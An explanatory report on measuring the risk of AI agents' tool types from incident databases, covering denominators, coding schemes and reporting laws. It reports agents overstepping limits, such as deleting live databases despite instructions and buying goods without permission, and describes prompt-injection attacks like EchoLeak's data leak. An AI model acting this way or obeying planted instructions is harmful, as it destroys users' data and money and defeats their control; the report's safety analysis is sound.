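# Estimating the risk of AI agents' tools from recorded incidents

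## What a base rate for a tool type would measure

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal set by a user. For example, an agent with access to a mail account can send an email that a chatbot could only draft. An agent's mistakes can therefore have effects outside the conversation. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) mentions agents deleting live databases and exposing hundreds of thousands of patient records.

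Researchers and public bodies now collect reports of incidents involving AI agents, and people who run agents would like to learn from them which tools are riskier, and by how much. For example, a company might want to know whether to worry more about an agent that runs code or one that queries its customer database. Road-safety statisticians answer a similar question by dividing crashes by miles driven. This gives a base rate, which is how often something goes wrong for a given amount of use, without knowing anything about the particular driver. A base rate for agents' tools would also divide incidents by use, but it is harder to calculate because it is less obvious what counts as a tool, an incident or a unit of use.

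### Agents, tool calls and tool types

There is no generally agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a minimal definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describing an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. In *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that works on economic policy, adds goals and a degree of autonomy. The difference hardly matters for counting, since both definitions are based on tools.

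A tool call is one request by an agent to an outside function. The language model writes a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs, other software carries out the operation, and the result goes back to the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, describes this as a loop that continues until the model stops requesting tools. Calls are the easiest thing to count because every action passes through software that can log it.

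Tools fall roughly into four types:

- API calls. An API (application programming interface) is a channel through which one program makes requests of another. An agent that books a meeting sends a request to a calendar service.
- Code execution. The agent runs programs or commands on a computer, often through a shell, which accepts typed commands. An agent that fixes a bug runs the project's tests.
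- Database access. The agent reads or changes stored records. Asked for last month's sales, it sends a query to the sales database.
- Web browsing. The agent opens pages, and sometimes clicks and types on them. An agent that compares train fares reads the sites of several operators.

Counts of calls by tool type are rough because a single call can belong to more than one type. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) analyzed 5,816 tool calls from a workshop for data curators, and 47% of them went to Bash, a common shell. Some of those commands used curl, a small program that sends requests over the internet, to fetch material from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Such a call is code execution if classified by the tool's name, but an API call, and arguably database access, if classified by its effect. Two careful people could therefore count the same log and report different totals for each type.

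The types also mix harmless and dangerous uses. Stein sorted 177,436 public agent tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something in the outside world. Tools within each of the four types can differ in this respect, as when one database tool only looks up records and another can erase them. A base rate for "database access" averages over both and may describe neither very well.

### Harm, near misses and proofs that harm is possible

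The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) distinguishes harm that happened from harm that could have happened. It defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legal protections, or to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property, so a wiped customer database can qualify even if nobody gets hurt. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies this definition to agents unchanged.

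In the same scheme, an AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, such as when an agent issues a command to delete a folder of invoices and a permission check blocks it.

A demonstrated vulnerability also fits the definition of a hazard, but somebody set out to produce it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public records, compares two events from 2025. A coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave things alone. A month earlier, researchers had shown with an attack known as EchoLeak that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on the malicious content. The Replit event destroyed real data, but nobody documented harm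 to any customer from EchoLeak.

For a base rate, the useful definition of an incident is the narrow one, an event in which an agent's action led to actual harm. Kumar and colleagues found realized harm, meaning a consequence that a real party suffered, in 81 of the 336 registry records in which a generative AI system itself acted. Counting all 336 as incidents would make the numerator about four times as large, and would probably inflate it more for some tools than for others, because researchers choose which products to attack.

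EchoLeak is also an example of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. The content may be an email or a web page, and Ezell and colleagues point out that even a tool's description can carry such instructions. Stein observes that an agent is more likely to encounter planted instructions when it has access to the open web, and that it can act on them only if it also has a tool to act with. An agent with only a browser might read a malicious page and at worst summarise it badly, but if the agent also had a payment tool, the same page could cost money. So the rate for one tool type depends partly on which other tools agents tend to have alongside it.

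### From a count to a rate

The base rate of a tool type is its number of incidents divided by its exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred. Epidemiologists have long used the same fraction. Columbia University's teaching page *Incidence Rate* defines it as the number of new cases of a disease divided by the total time that the people under observation spent at risk.

Relative risk is one base rate divided by another. In a made-up study from the UNC Department of Epidemiology (2015), at the University of North Carolina, 60 of 200 car workers who breathe petrol fumes develop a respiratory illness, against 25 of 200 workers who do not. The risks are 0.30 and 0.125, and their ratio is 2.4. (Epidemiologists use "exposure" for contact with the fumes. For agents' tools the word means the amount of use, as it does in insurance.)

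As an invented example, suppose that in one year code execution led to 60 incidents in 500 million calls, and database access led to 12 in 50 million.

Code execution has five times as many incidents as database access. It has 60 incidents in 500 million calls, or 0.12 per million, while database access has 12 in 50 million, or 0.24 per million. The relative risk of code execution against database access is therefore 0.5. Ranking the two by incident count would make code execution look more dangerous, although a database call was twice as likely to end in harm.

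The ratio of 0.5 holds only when the denominator is calls. Suppose the 500 million commands came from 5 million tasks with 100 commands each, while the 50 million queries came from 50 million tasks with one query each. Suppose also that the systems ran for 20,000 system-years with code execution and 5,000 with database access, where a system-year is one deployed agent operating for a year. These numbers are also invented.

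| Unit of exposure | Code execution | Database access | Relative risk (code / database) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (count of incidents) | 60 | 12 | 5 (a ratio of counts, not a risk) |
| Per million calls | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Per million tasks | 12 | 0.24 | 50 |
| Per thousand system-years | 3 | 2.4 | 1.25 |

Each row divides the same incident counts by a different denominator, so code execution comes out half as risky as database access, fifty times as risky, or about equally risky.

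The task row can be calculated from the call row if every call has the same small chance *p* of an incident, independently of the others. The chance of at least one incident in a task of *n* calls is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to *n* × *p* when *p* is tiny. At 0.12 incidents per million commands, about 12 in every million tasks of a hundred commands would have an incident. Real calls are unlikely to meet these conditions. An agent that has misunderstood its job may issue twenty bad commands in a row, while thousands of other commands only list the contents of a folder. Where task-level data exist, it is safer to count the tasks that had incidents than to estimate from the rate per call.

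A hundred commands in one task is high for an average, though not absurd. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collects records of 363,624 tasks, 635,886 sessions and about 28.5 million tool calls by coding agents on GitHub, where many developers keep their code. Sessions that left a log averaged 45.6 calls, and 37.4% of all calls were shell interactions. That comes to about 17 shell calls per session and about 29 per task, because a task in these data can run over several sessions.

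In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected 2 million tool calls from almost 18,000 coding sessions. More than 45% were shell commands, or around 50 per session. Some of the gap between 17 and 50 comes from terminology, because a session in *SWE-chat* is closer to what Richards and colleagues call a task. Comparing incidents per session across the two datasets would therefore mean comparing different amounts of work.

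Even the call is an inconsistent unit, because the amount of work done per call can depend on the tool type. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared tool interfaces for agents that do office work. Agents with only a shell made fewer calls than agents with only typed tools, each built for a particular operation, and individual calls succeeded about as often. The paper tentatively attributes the lower number of calls to shell commands that bundle repeated operations, each of which would otherwise need its own call. If a company moved its agents from typed tools to a shell, and they did the same work with half the calls and the same number of incidents, the rate per call would double even though nothing had become more dangerous.

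Anthropic sampled 998,481 individual calls, and notes that this over-represents deployments that make many calls in sequence, such as software work with repeated file edits. The sample therefore fairly represents what agents use their calls for, but it is a poor guide to how many deployments use a given tool.

The right unit depends on the decision. The rate per call suits somebody deciding whether to review a particular command, the rate per task suits somebody deciding whether to give an agent a job, and the rate per system-year suits somebody budgeting for a year of losses. A relative risk has to be quoted with its unit.

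### What an estimate needs

An incident rate gives the same weight to an incident that wastes an afternoon and one that destroys a company. Perset and Aranda describe risk as a function of both the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. The simplest such function is expected loss, which is probability times damage. In the invented example, suppose the average code-execution incident costs $50,000 and the average database incident $10,000. A million code-execution calls then have an expected loss of 0.12 × $50,000 = $6,000, and a million database calls 0.24 × $10,000 = $2,400. Code execution is again the more expensive tool, this time per call, by a factor of 2.5. However, these averages can depend heavily on a single incident. Eleven database incidents at $1,000 and one at $109,000 also average $10,000, but in a year without the large one, the average would be only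 $1,000.

An estimate of a tool type's risk therefore needs four quantities.

1. The count of incidents by tool type. This requires records that name the tool, and many do not: in the registry of Kumar and colleagues, the field for tool access reads "unknown" in all 487 records.
2. The exposure, in a stated unit and for the same population and period as the count. The calls that Richards and colleagues collected come from public code repositories, so they cannot serve as the denominator for incidents in private company databases.
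3. The reporting rate, the share of actual incidents that reach the record. If it is the same for two tool types it cancels out of their relative risk. If it differs, the ratio is off by the same factor until someone corrects for it.
4. The damage per incident, as a spread of losses if possible and not only an average. Kumar and colleagues left financial losses out of their analysis because too few of their sources gave them.

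## Public incident records and what they leave out

The first of these quantities, a count of incidents by tool type, has to come from somebody's record of things going wrong. Several organisations keep public records of AI incidents, and security researchers have kept records of software flaws for much longer. Nobody set these collections up to compare agents' tools, and almost none of them has a field for the tool that an agent used. (A few narrower collections cover agents alone, among them Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* and a list kept by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.)

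### The general incident databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document about harm from an AI system, and human editors review the submissions. Each document is a "report", and the editors group all reports about one event under a single numbered incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gave totals of roughly 3,000 reports and just over 750 incidents. Less than two years later, in May 2026, the number of reports had about doubled to 6,173, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). The database now has at least 1,600 incidents. Incident numbers have passed 1,800, but they are not an exact count, because editors retire a number when two records describe the same event.

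*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. Editors leave out an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They do not try to verify every allegation. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a bank employee who stops a victim from sending money to a scammer. A robot that detects its own odd movements and shuts down usually doesn't count. The same rule would probably exclude the blocked command to delete a folder of invoices, which the OECD would call a hazard.

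A count from this database includes some events in which nobody was harmed. To count only the events that caused harm, someone would have to check the records one by one.

AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") is an independent public-interest project with a similar repository of well over 1,000 entries. It also accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them. An entry can be a controversy that caused no harm. The submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, invites cases in which secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash, as well as cases of demonstrable harm.

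The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger than the AI Incident Database, with about 18,935 entries in late 2026, largely because software assembles it from the news. The software takes articles from Event Registry, a news-collection service, groups those about the same event, and labels the event an incident or a hazard. The total includes hazards as well as incidents, so the difference in size between the two collections doesn't measure the difference in how much harm each has found.

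Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology run the AI Incident Tracker, which takes all its events from the AI Incident Database, so adding the two totals would count the same events twice. According to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, a language model reads the reports on 1,600 incidents from the database and classifies each by risk, cause, harm and severity. The AI Incident Database says the severity scale was needed because the tracker's seven risk domains have no categories for physical harm, financial loss or property damage. MIT cautions that the labels come from an automated classifier working on raw submissions.

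### Vulnerability records

Security researchers record flaws rather than events. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed software flaw an identifying number. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the programme with federal funding, while software companies and other authorised bodies assign the numbers and write the entries. CVE now has more than 300,000 entries. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) republishes them in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and adds details to many, such as a severity score, the type of weakness and the affected versions.

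MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with a few dozen case studies, some of real attacks and others of exercises by researchers. ATLAS comes closest to having a category for tools, because one of its techniques is getting an agent to invoke a tool on the attacker's behalf. However, it covers only attacks, so it excludes incidents such as an agent deleting the wrong files by accident.

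| Source | Run by | What one entry stands for | How entries get in | Size | Field for the agent's tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | An event with alleged harm or near harm | Anyone submits, editors review | 6,173 reports (May 2026), at least 1,600 incidents | No, but a general field for systems sometimes names one |
| AIAAIC | Independent project | An incident or controversy | Anyone submits, staff review | Well over 1,000 | No |
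| OECD monitor | OECD | An incident or hazard in the news | Software groups news articles | About 18,935 (late 2026) | No |
| MIT tracker | MIT | An incident from the AI Incident Database | A language model classifies existing reports | 1,600 | No |
| CVE and NVD | MITRE and NIST | A flaw in a product | Authorised bodies write entries, NIST adds details | More than 300,000 | No, only the affected product |
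| ATLAS | MITRE | An attack technique or a case study | MITRE and outside contributors | A few dozen case studies | Partly, through the attack technique |

Vulnerability databases list software flaws, so the number of entries has no fixed relation to the number of harmful incidents. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has one CVE entry and no documented victims. A flaw that criminals used against a thousand companies would also have one entry. An agent that misreads its instructions and wipes a database using a valid password would normally have none, because no software had the kind of flaw these databases list. A separate US government list identifies flaws that attackers are known to have used, but it also has one entry per flaw, regardless of the number of victims.

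Counting CVE entries by tool type would mostly show where researchers had looked for flaws and found them. To deal with this, Atherton and McGregor file a vulnerability report as an "issue" and count it as an incident only when someone exploits the flaw or a real target comes close to harm. For example, the database includes an incident in which someone reportedly exploited an automated workflow at Cline, which makes a coding agent, and published an unauthorised version of Cline's software. A paper showing that the same attack was possible would have been filed as an issue.

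### Why the tool is hard to find

In 2026, a coding agent in Cursor, a program for writing software, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists the harm as economic and reputational, the business function as information technology management, and the AI system's tasks as "content generation" and "goal-driven organisation". None of these fields shows whether the agent ran a command, sent a database query or called an API. The page also lists real estate as one of the industries, which looks like a mistake about the kind of rentals the company manages.

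The AI Incident Database does better on this event. Its records have a field called "implicated systems", and the tags for PocketOS include the Railway API, which is used to manage servers at the hosting company Railway. For another deletion, at the online course provider DataTalks.Club, the tags include Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud servers. Both incidents are listed on the database's *AI agent systems* page.

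Other records on the same page have no such tag. For the Replit deletion, the tags list the Replit agent and broad classes such as code assistants, but no database or shell. For the incident in which Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, bought groceries without permission, the tags list Operator, the delivery service Instacart and the model GPT-4, but not the browser, which was the tool Operator used. A researcher who searched the tags for APIs, databases and browsers would find PocketOS but miss the other two incidents.

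The search would also return events where the tagged system was something other than the agent's tool, because editors list every system involved in an event in this one field. A ransomware attack from July 2026 is tagged "MySQL databases", after a common type of database, and according to its title the attacker targeted a production database. The tag alone cannot show whether a database was the agent's tool, its target or both.

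Older records are likely to have more missing tags. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to tag new incidents with both a specific system and a broader class where the evidence supports them, but editors who change an old record for another reason need not fill in missing tags. An apparent increase in incidents involving APIs could therefore come from better tagging. Before applying the label "AI agent systems", editors also look for evidence that the system carried out several consequential steps. Neither tool access nor a company's use of the word "agent" in its advertising is enough. This excludes ordinary chatbots, but it might also exclude an agent that caused harm with a single API call.

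The language model that classifies incidents for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* already fills in fields such as intent and timing, and it could also fill in one for tools. But it could extract only what the reports contain, and a journalist writing about a lost database may have had no reason to ask which command deleted it. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) found gaps in how existing databases collect and categorise incidents, and proposed a common structure for them. This structure would make records easier to combine, but it would not supply details missing from the original reports.

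### Which events reach the records

Databases that depend on news and other public documents favour events with an identifiable victim. Editors of the AI Incident Database must be able to state what happened, to whom, and in what setting, and journalists need much the same for a story. Many of the accidents on the database's page about agents happened to company founders, software engineers and AI researchers, who are unusually likely to recognise what went wrong and write about it publicly.

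The Operator purchase, for example, cost Geoffrey Fowler $31.43. Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, was trying out the agent and wrote about what happened. This was probably not among the most serious unauthorised purchases by an agent, and other people who lost thirty dollars in the same way are probably not in the database.

Companies often have reasons not to report incidents. McGregor notes that a company needs a catalogue of its products' failures to improve the products, but that the catalogue can become evidence in a product-liability case. He thinks this makes records of accidents politically harder to collect than records of security flaws, which companies already cooperate on. If an agent wipes a company's internal database and the backups work, the company gains little by telling anyone.

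The editors' interests also affect the counts. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, covers 148 incident numbers that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. He placed 11 of them in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Another 15 have titles about Kosovo, mostly concerning manipulated videos and images of politicians. He found these after noticing reports about an election there and working backwards through the local press. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what he researched in those months. Some of the added incidents were also old, including a false arrest from 2021.

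Even the group of 11 includes events that are not agent incidents in the narrow sense. One is a prompt injection hidden in a Brazilian court petition, reportedly to manipulate a court's AI system. Another involves a criminal group that allegedly used Google's Gemini to build fake websites. In that case people caused the harm with model-generated material, and the incident's title does not indicate that an agent acted for them. The group also excludes several late-July events involving agents, which missed the cut-off and went into the next batch.

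This selection probably affects some types of tool more than others, which would bias comparisons between them. The loss of a database is sudden, and its owner notices. But suppose an agent browsing the web copies an outdated price into a spreadsheet, and the company orders too much stock. The loss might be just as large, but the company may never trace it to the agent, and no sudden event prompts a report. If this pattern is common, public records overrepresent destructive commands relative to web browsing. That is an educated guess, because nobody has compared these records with a complete log of what agents did. Atherton and McGregor advise against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible denominator and an account of the bias in coverage.

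### What it takes to find a cause

Suppose that every incident reached the records and that each record named the tool. It would still be unclear why the incidents happened. A list might show ten deletions through a shell without showing whether the shell, the model or a vague instruction was at fault. In August 2025, Ezell and colleagues set out what an investigator would need in order to tell. They borrowed their approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes that runs from a person's error back to working conditions and management. For agents they propose three kinds of cause:

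- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include the training data, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes messages between the model and its tools.
- Contextual factors come from the situation. The task may be vague, a web page may contain planted instructions, or the agent may have access to more tools than the job requires.
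- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, to understand it, to choose a sensible action or to carry the action out. The term describes observable behaviour and does not imply that an agent thinks as a person does.

A single incident can have several causes. If an agent sends private data to a stranger because of instructions on a web page, the page was malicious, the agent failed to distinguish the page's instructions from its user's, and the scaffolding may have failed to filter the page. Each cause suggests a different remedy. The developer could improve the filter, or the company using the agent could block the site.

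Investigators can use three kinds of information to decide between these explanations. Activity logs contain the prompts, the model's written reasoning, its actions and the results it got back. System documentation covers the exact model version and recent changes to it, and investigators may also need access to the system to rerun the event. Tool information includes the tool's name and version, the actions it allows, how the agent gained access, the tool's state before and after the event, and any errors.

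If an agent deleted a database, the tool information could show whether the user had given it permission to delete or it had found the password in a file, but not what the agent understood its task to be. In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, tool information is relevant only to contextual factors, while the model's reasoning and actions are relevant to all three kinds of factor. So even a public record with a properly completed tool field would give an investigator only part of what they need.

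Public databases lack most of this information because the people who compile them do not have it. Developers and the companies that run agents hold the logs, which can contain personal data and trade secrets, and they have little incentive to publish findings that make them look bad. Logs are also deleted. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and had agreements with some approved customers to keep nothing. The AI Incident Database dates an incident with an internal agent at Meta to 18 March 2026 but added it no earlier than May. Under a 30-day policy, the logs of such an event would be gone by then unless somebody had deliberately saved them.

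Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to EchoLeak. They could tell from public information that Copilot's scaffolding had not stopped the malicious email or the data leak, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had recognised them as foreign and complied anyway. Investigators would need Copilot's logs and reasoning, and documentation of its defences before and after Microsoft's fix, to find out.

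The framework seems sensible, but this one example is a weak test of it because the investigators' material was missing. We don't yet know whether two teams with the same full logs would agree on the cause. The model's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, because it does not always match the process that produced the action.

### What mandatory reporting adds

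A regulator can demand logs that a volunteer editor cannot get. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, therefore proposes combining mandatory reports with other channels. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require reports of some AI incidents. Whether these laws cover an accident like the one at PocketOS depends on their reporting thresholds.

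Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition applies to two different duties.

Article 73 applies to companies that provide high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes certain systems for hiring, law enforcement and operating critical infrastructure. These companies generally have 15 days to report an incident, 10 if someone has died, or two for the most serious disruptions of infrastructure. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the new starting dates for the high-risk duties. Even after those dates, Article 73 would not cover the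 deletion at PocketOS, because an ordinary coding agent is not in the high-risk category.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. The Act calls these models "models with systemic risk". Under the EU's code of practice for these developers, which was still a draft when Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, reports should include the chain of events and an analysis of root causes. This is much closer to what an investigator needs than what a news article provides.

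Whether a deleted database qualifies depends on the words "serious harm to property". The Act sets no monetary threshold and does not state whether lost data are property. A company that permanently lost all its customer records could reasonably argue that its loss qualifies, but one that restored everything in an afternoon could not. The duty to report falls on the model's developer, in this case Anthropic, which may not learn of such an incident because the agent ran in Cursor's product and the loss fell on PocketOS and its customers.

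California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and sets the bar far higher. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

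- death or injury that results from someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

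A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A deleted company database would fall far below either threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). Developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. The law largely follows California's approach and also aims at catastrophic harm, so it would not cover an ordinary deletion either.

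These laws may produce detailed accounts of a few very serious events. They will add little to counts of incidents by tool type, because common accidents fall below the reporting thresholds and the public may see few details of the incidents that meet them. California, for example, exempts the reports from its public-records law and plans to publish anonymised summaries.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an older law that does not mention AI agents, is more likely to cover a deleted database. It treats the accidental destruction or loss of personal data through a breach of security as a personal data breach. The organisation responsible for the data must notify the authorities within 72 hours of learning about the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The AI Incident Database includes a case in which an agent reportedly altered personal data and viewed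 invoices, in a breach reported to Spain's data protection authority. Data protection authorities may therefore hold notifications of agent accidents that appear in no AI incident database. These notifications would be difficult to find because the regulation requires them to describe the breach and its likely consequences, but not to name the tool that caused it.

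## Collections of agent incidents coded by researchers

Because the general databases rarely name the tool, several groups have built narrower collections of agent incidents and coded them. Coding an incident means reading its sources and filling in the same fields for every incident, such as who acted and whether anyone was harmed. Four collections from 2026 are the Agent Incident Registry (487 records), a Carnegie Mellon University study (695 incidents), a corpus that supports a governance framework called CASE (62 failures), and METR's list (44 incidents). None of them codes the type of tool in a usable way, and their counts depend heavily on how the researchers found the incidents.

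### How the Agent Incident Registry works

Kumar and colleagues found 602 candidate records by searching 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, write-ups by companies and independent researchers, academic papers, press reports and court records. To find records that described the same event, they looked for shared identifiers, sources or quotations and for similar titles, and a curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, covering events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026.

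Kumar and colleagues required each record to have at least one source that they had retrieved, and a word-for-word quotation from it that establishes the event or the vulnerability. They left 52 other leads with no retrievable source out of every count. For 30 records, the original source was unavailable, so they accepted a secondary report and marked the record as medium confidence. The quotation proves that somebody made a claim in public, but not that every detail is true.

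Each record covers one event, campaign or vulnerability. A malware campaign with thousands of victims gets one record, and so does an incident in which an agent inconveniences one person. If researchers disclose a flaw and criminals later exploit it, the exploitation gets its own record only if it has a separate source and raises a separate question of harm.

The fields include who acted. In 380 records the agent itself did, in 69 the AI system was the target, and in 36 a person acted on what the system had produced. (In the other two, somebody only drew a response out of it.) Another field, the disclosure class, describes how the event became public:

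- In the wild: somebody observed a real attack, or an attempt at one.
- Safety failure: something went wrong although no attacker had supplied a trigger.
- Responsible disclosure: a researcher or company reported a flaw in a product already in use.
- Research demonstration: researchers produced the failure themselves to show that it was possible.

One curator made or settled all the initial labels. A second person then checked every record but could see those labels. Such a check can catch slips, but we don't know how often two people working separately would have chosen the same label. Who acted was debatable in 113 records. Depending on how one resolves these, the share of records with realized harm, among those in which an agent acted, could be from 27% to 42%.

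The registry also has a commercial owner. Kumar and his co-authors all work for Anaconda, a software company, and Anaconda (2026) announced in August that it had bought Enkrypt AI, the security company that hosts the registry. The researchers disclose in their paper that their employer sells agent-security products, which they call a conflict of interest relevant to collection and coding. In October, Help Net Security's *Anaconda combines agent swarms with autonomous security testing* (2026) listed the registry among the security features of Anaconda's platform and described it as "an independent way to confirm security claims beyond vendor statements". The claim of independence is hard to accept because a vendor runs the registry. The researchers planned a correction process independent of their employer, but it was not yet operating when they froze the data.

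A company that sells protection for agents benefits if agents look dangerous. This incentive doesn't seem to have biased the harm label, since Kumar and colleagues coded EchoLeak as a demonstration even though they cite a paper with a title that describes it as a "real-world" exploit. It is harder to check from outside whether the incentive affected which events they looked for.

### Realized harm by disclosure class

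The left half of this table covers the whole registry, and the right half covers only the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. The figures in the right half are sums of the counts that Kumar and colleagues give for each level of autonomy.

| Disclosure class | All records | With realized harm | Generative AI system acted | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
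| Safety failure | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

A record's disclosure class almost determines whether it involves harm, because a researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it before anybody has been hurt. Exceptions include a demonstration in which an attacker's code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

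The left half is a poor guide to agents built on language models. By subtraction, at least 44 of the 92 safety failures, including 43 of the 87 with realized harm, did not involve generative AI. Nearly all of these concern physical machines, such as self-driving vehicles. The right half excludes them, so it is the better place to look for incidents involving agents' tools.

Records with realized harm make up 24% of the registry. This figure averages two very different groups, so it does not estimate the chance that an agent's mistake will hurt somebody. Of the 94 records of events in the wild and safety failures, 78 (83%) involved realized harm, compared with 3 of the 242 records of disclosures and demonstrations (about 1%). The overall share therefore depends on how many records of each kind reached the registry. If security researchers published another 242 flaws next year, again with three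 cases of harm, the share would fall from 24% to about 15% even if no agent had become safer.

The share of records with realized harm also depends on a few prolific publishers. One independent research site, Embrace the Red, is the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of the 75 has realized harm. Without that site, the share rises to 31% (81 of 261). Removing any one of the ten largest sources gives a share between 23% and 31%, and removing all ten gives 40% (67 of 166). Those ten sources supply about half of the records but only 14 of the 81 with realized harm.

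Kumar and colleagues give two uncertainty ranges for the 24%. The usual 95% interval, which treats every record as independent, is 20% to 29%. When they resampled the records in blocks, keeping those from the same source together, the range widened to 15% to 38%. Neither range accounts for unreported incidents or for the amount of use.

Differences in the mix of disclosure classes also make it hard to tell from the registry whether more autonomous systems are more dangerous. Realized harm appears in 8% of records about assistants, 8% of those about systems that need a person's approval, 24% of those about semi-autonomous systems and 54% of those about fully autonomous ones. But 33 of the 59 records about fully autonomous systems are events in the wild or safety failures, compared with only 2 of the 25 about systems that need approval. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the whole registry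 so that every level had the same mix of disclosure classes, the shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise. They don't treat the reweighted shares as reliable either, because they are based partly on groups of one or two records.

The same thing could easily happen with tools. If researchers publish many attacks on browser agents, a small share of the registry's browser records will involve harm, even if users of those agents regularly lose money.

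### Why the registry cannot rank tool types

The field closest to tool type is the attack surface, which has twelve values: enterprise assistant, coding agent, browser agent, computer-use agent, MCP server, agent framework, skill or plug-in, multi-agent system, memory store, consumer chatbot, autonomous operations, and other. A computer-use agent operates a computer through its screen. An MCP server provides tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. Most of the twelve values are products or components that can contain several types of tool, so they don't correspond well to the four tool types.

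| Tool type | Nearest surface | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|
| API calls | MCP server | An MCP server can offer any type of tool, and agents can call APIs without one |
| Code execution | Coding agent | Coding agents also query databases, call APIs and read web pages |
| Database access | None | A memory store holds what an agent has saved for later, not a company's records |
| Web browsing | Browser agent | Coding agents and office assistants can read web pages too |

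The deletion at Replit, for example, involved a coding agent and a database, but only the coding agent has a matching surface. A record can also have several surfaces, so counts by surface may add up to more than the number of records.

A separate field for tool access would be more useful, but it is marked "unknown" in every record. Kumar and colleagues present the registry as an improvement on general databases partly because its scheme requires fields about the agent's mechanism, including what its tools could do. However, the scheme accepts "unknown" as an answer. In some cases the tool is public knowledge. For example, the AI Incident Database names the Railway API in its record of the PocketOS deletion. The coders may therefore have left some tools as "unknown" by choice, and not only because the sources didn't mention them.

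The registry also uses codes from OWASP, an organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its list for agents includes "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" and "Unexpected Code Execution". A count of "Unexpected Code Execution" would miss many accidents with code-execution tools, because the category covers commands that reached a place where they should not have been able to run. An agent that wipes a folder using a shell it had permission to use would fit better under tool misuse, which also covers misuse of other tools, such as a payment API. The categories overlap, with 964 codes spread over 451 records. Fixed rules assigned all the codes in 175 of those records.

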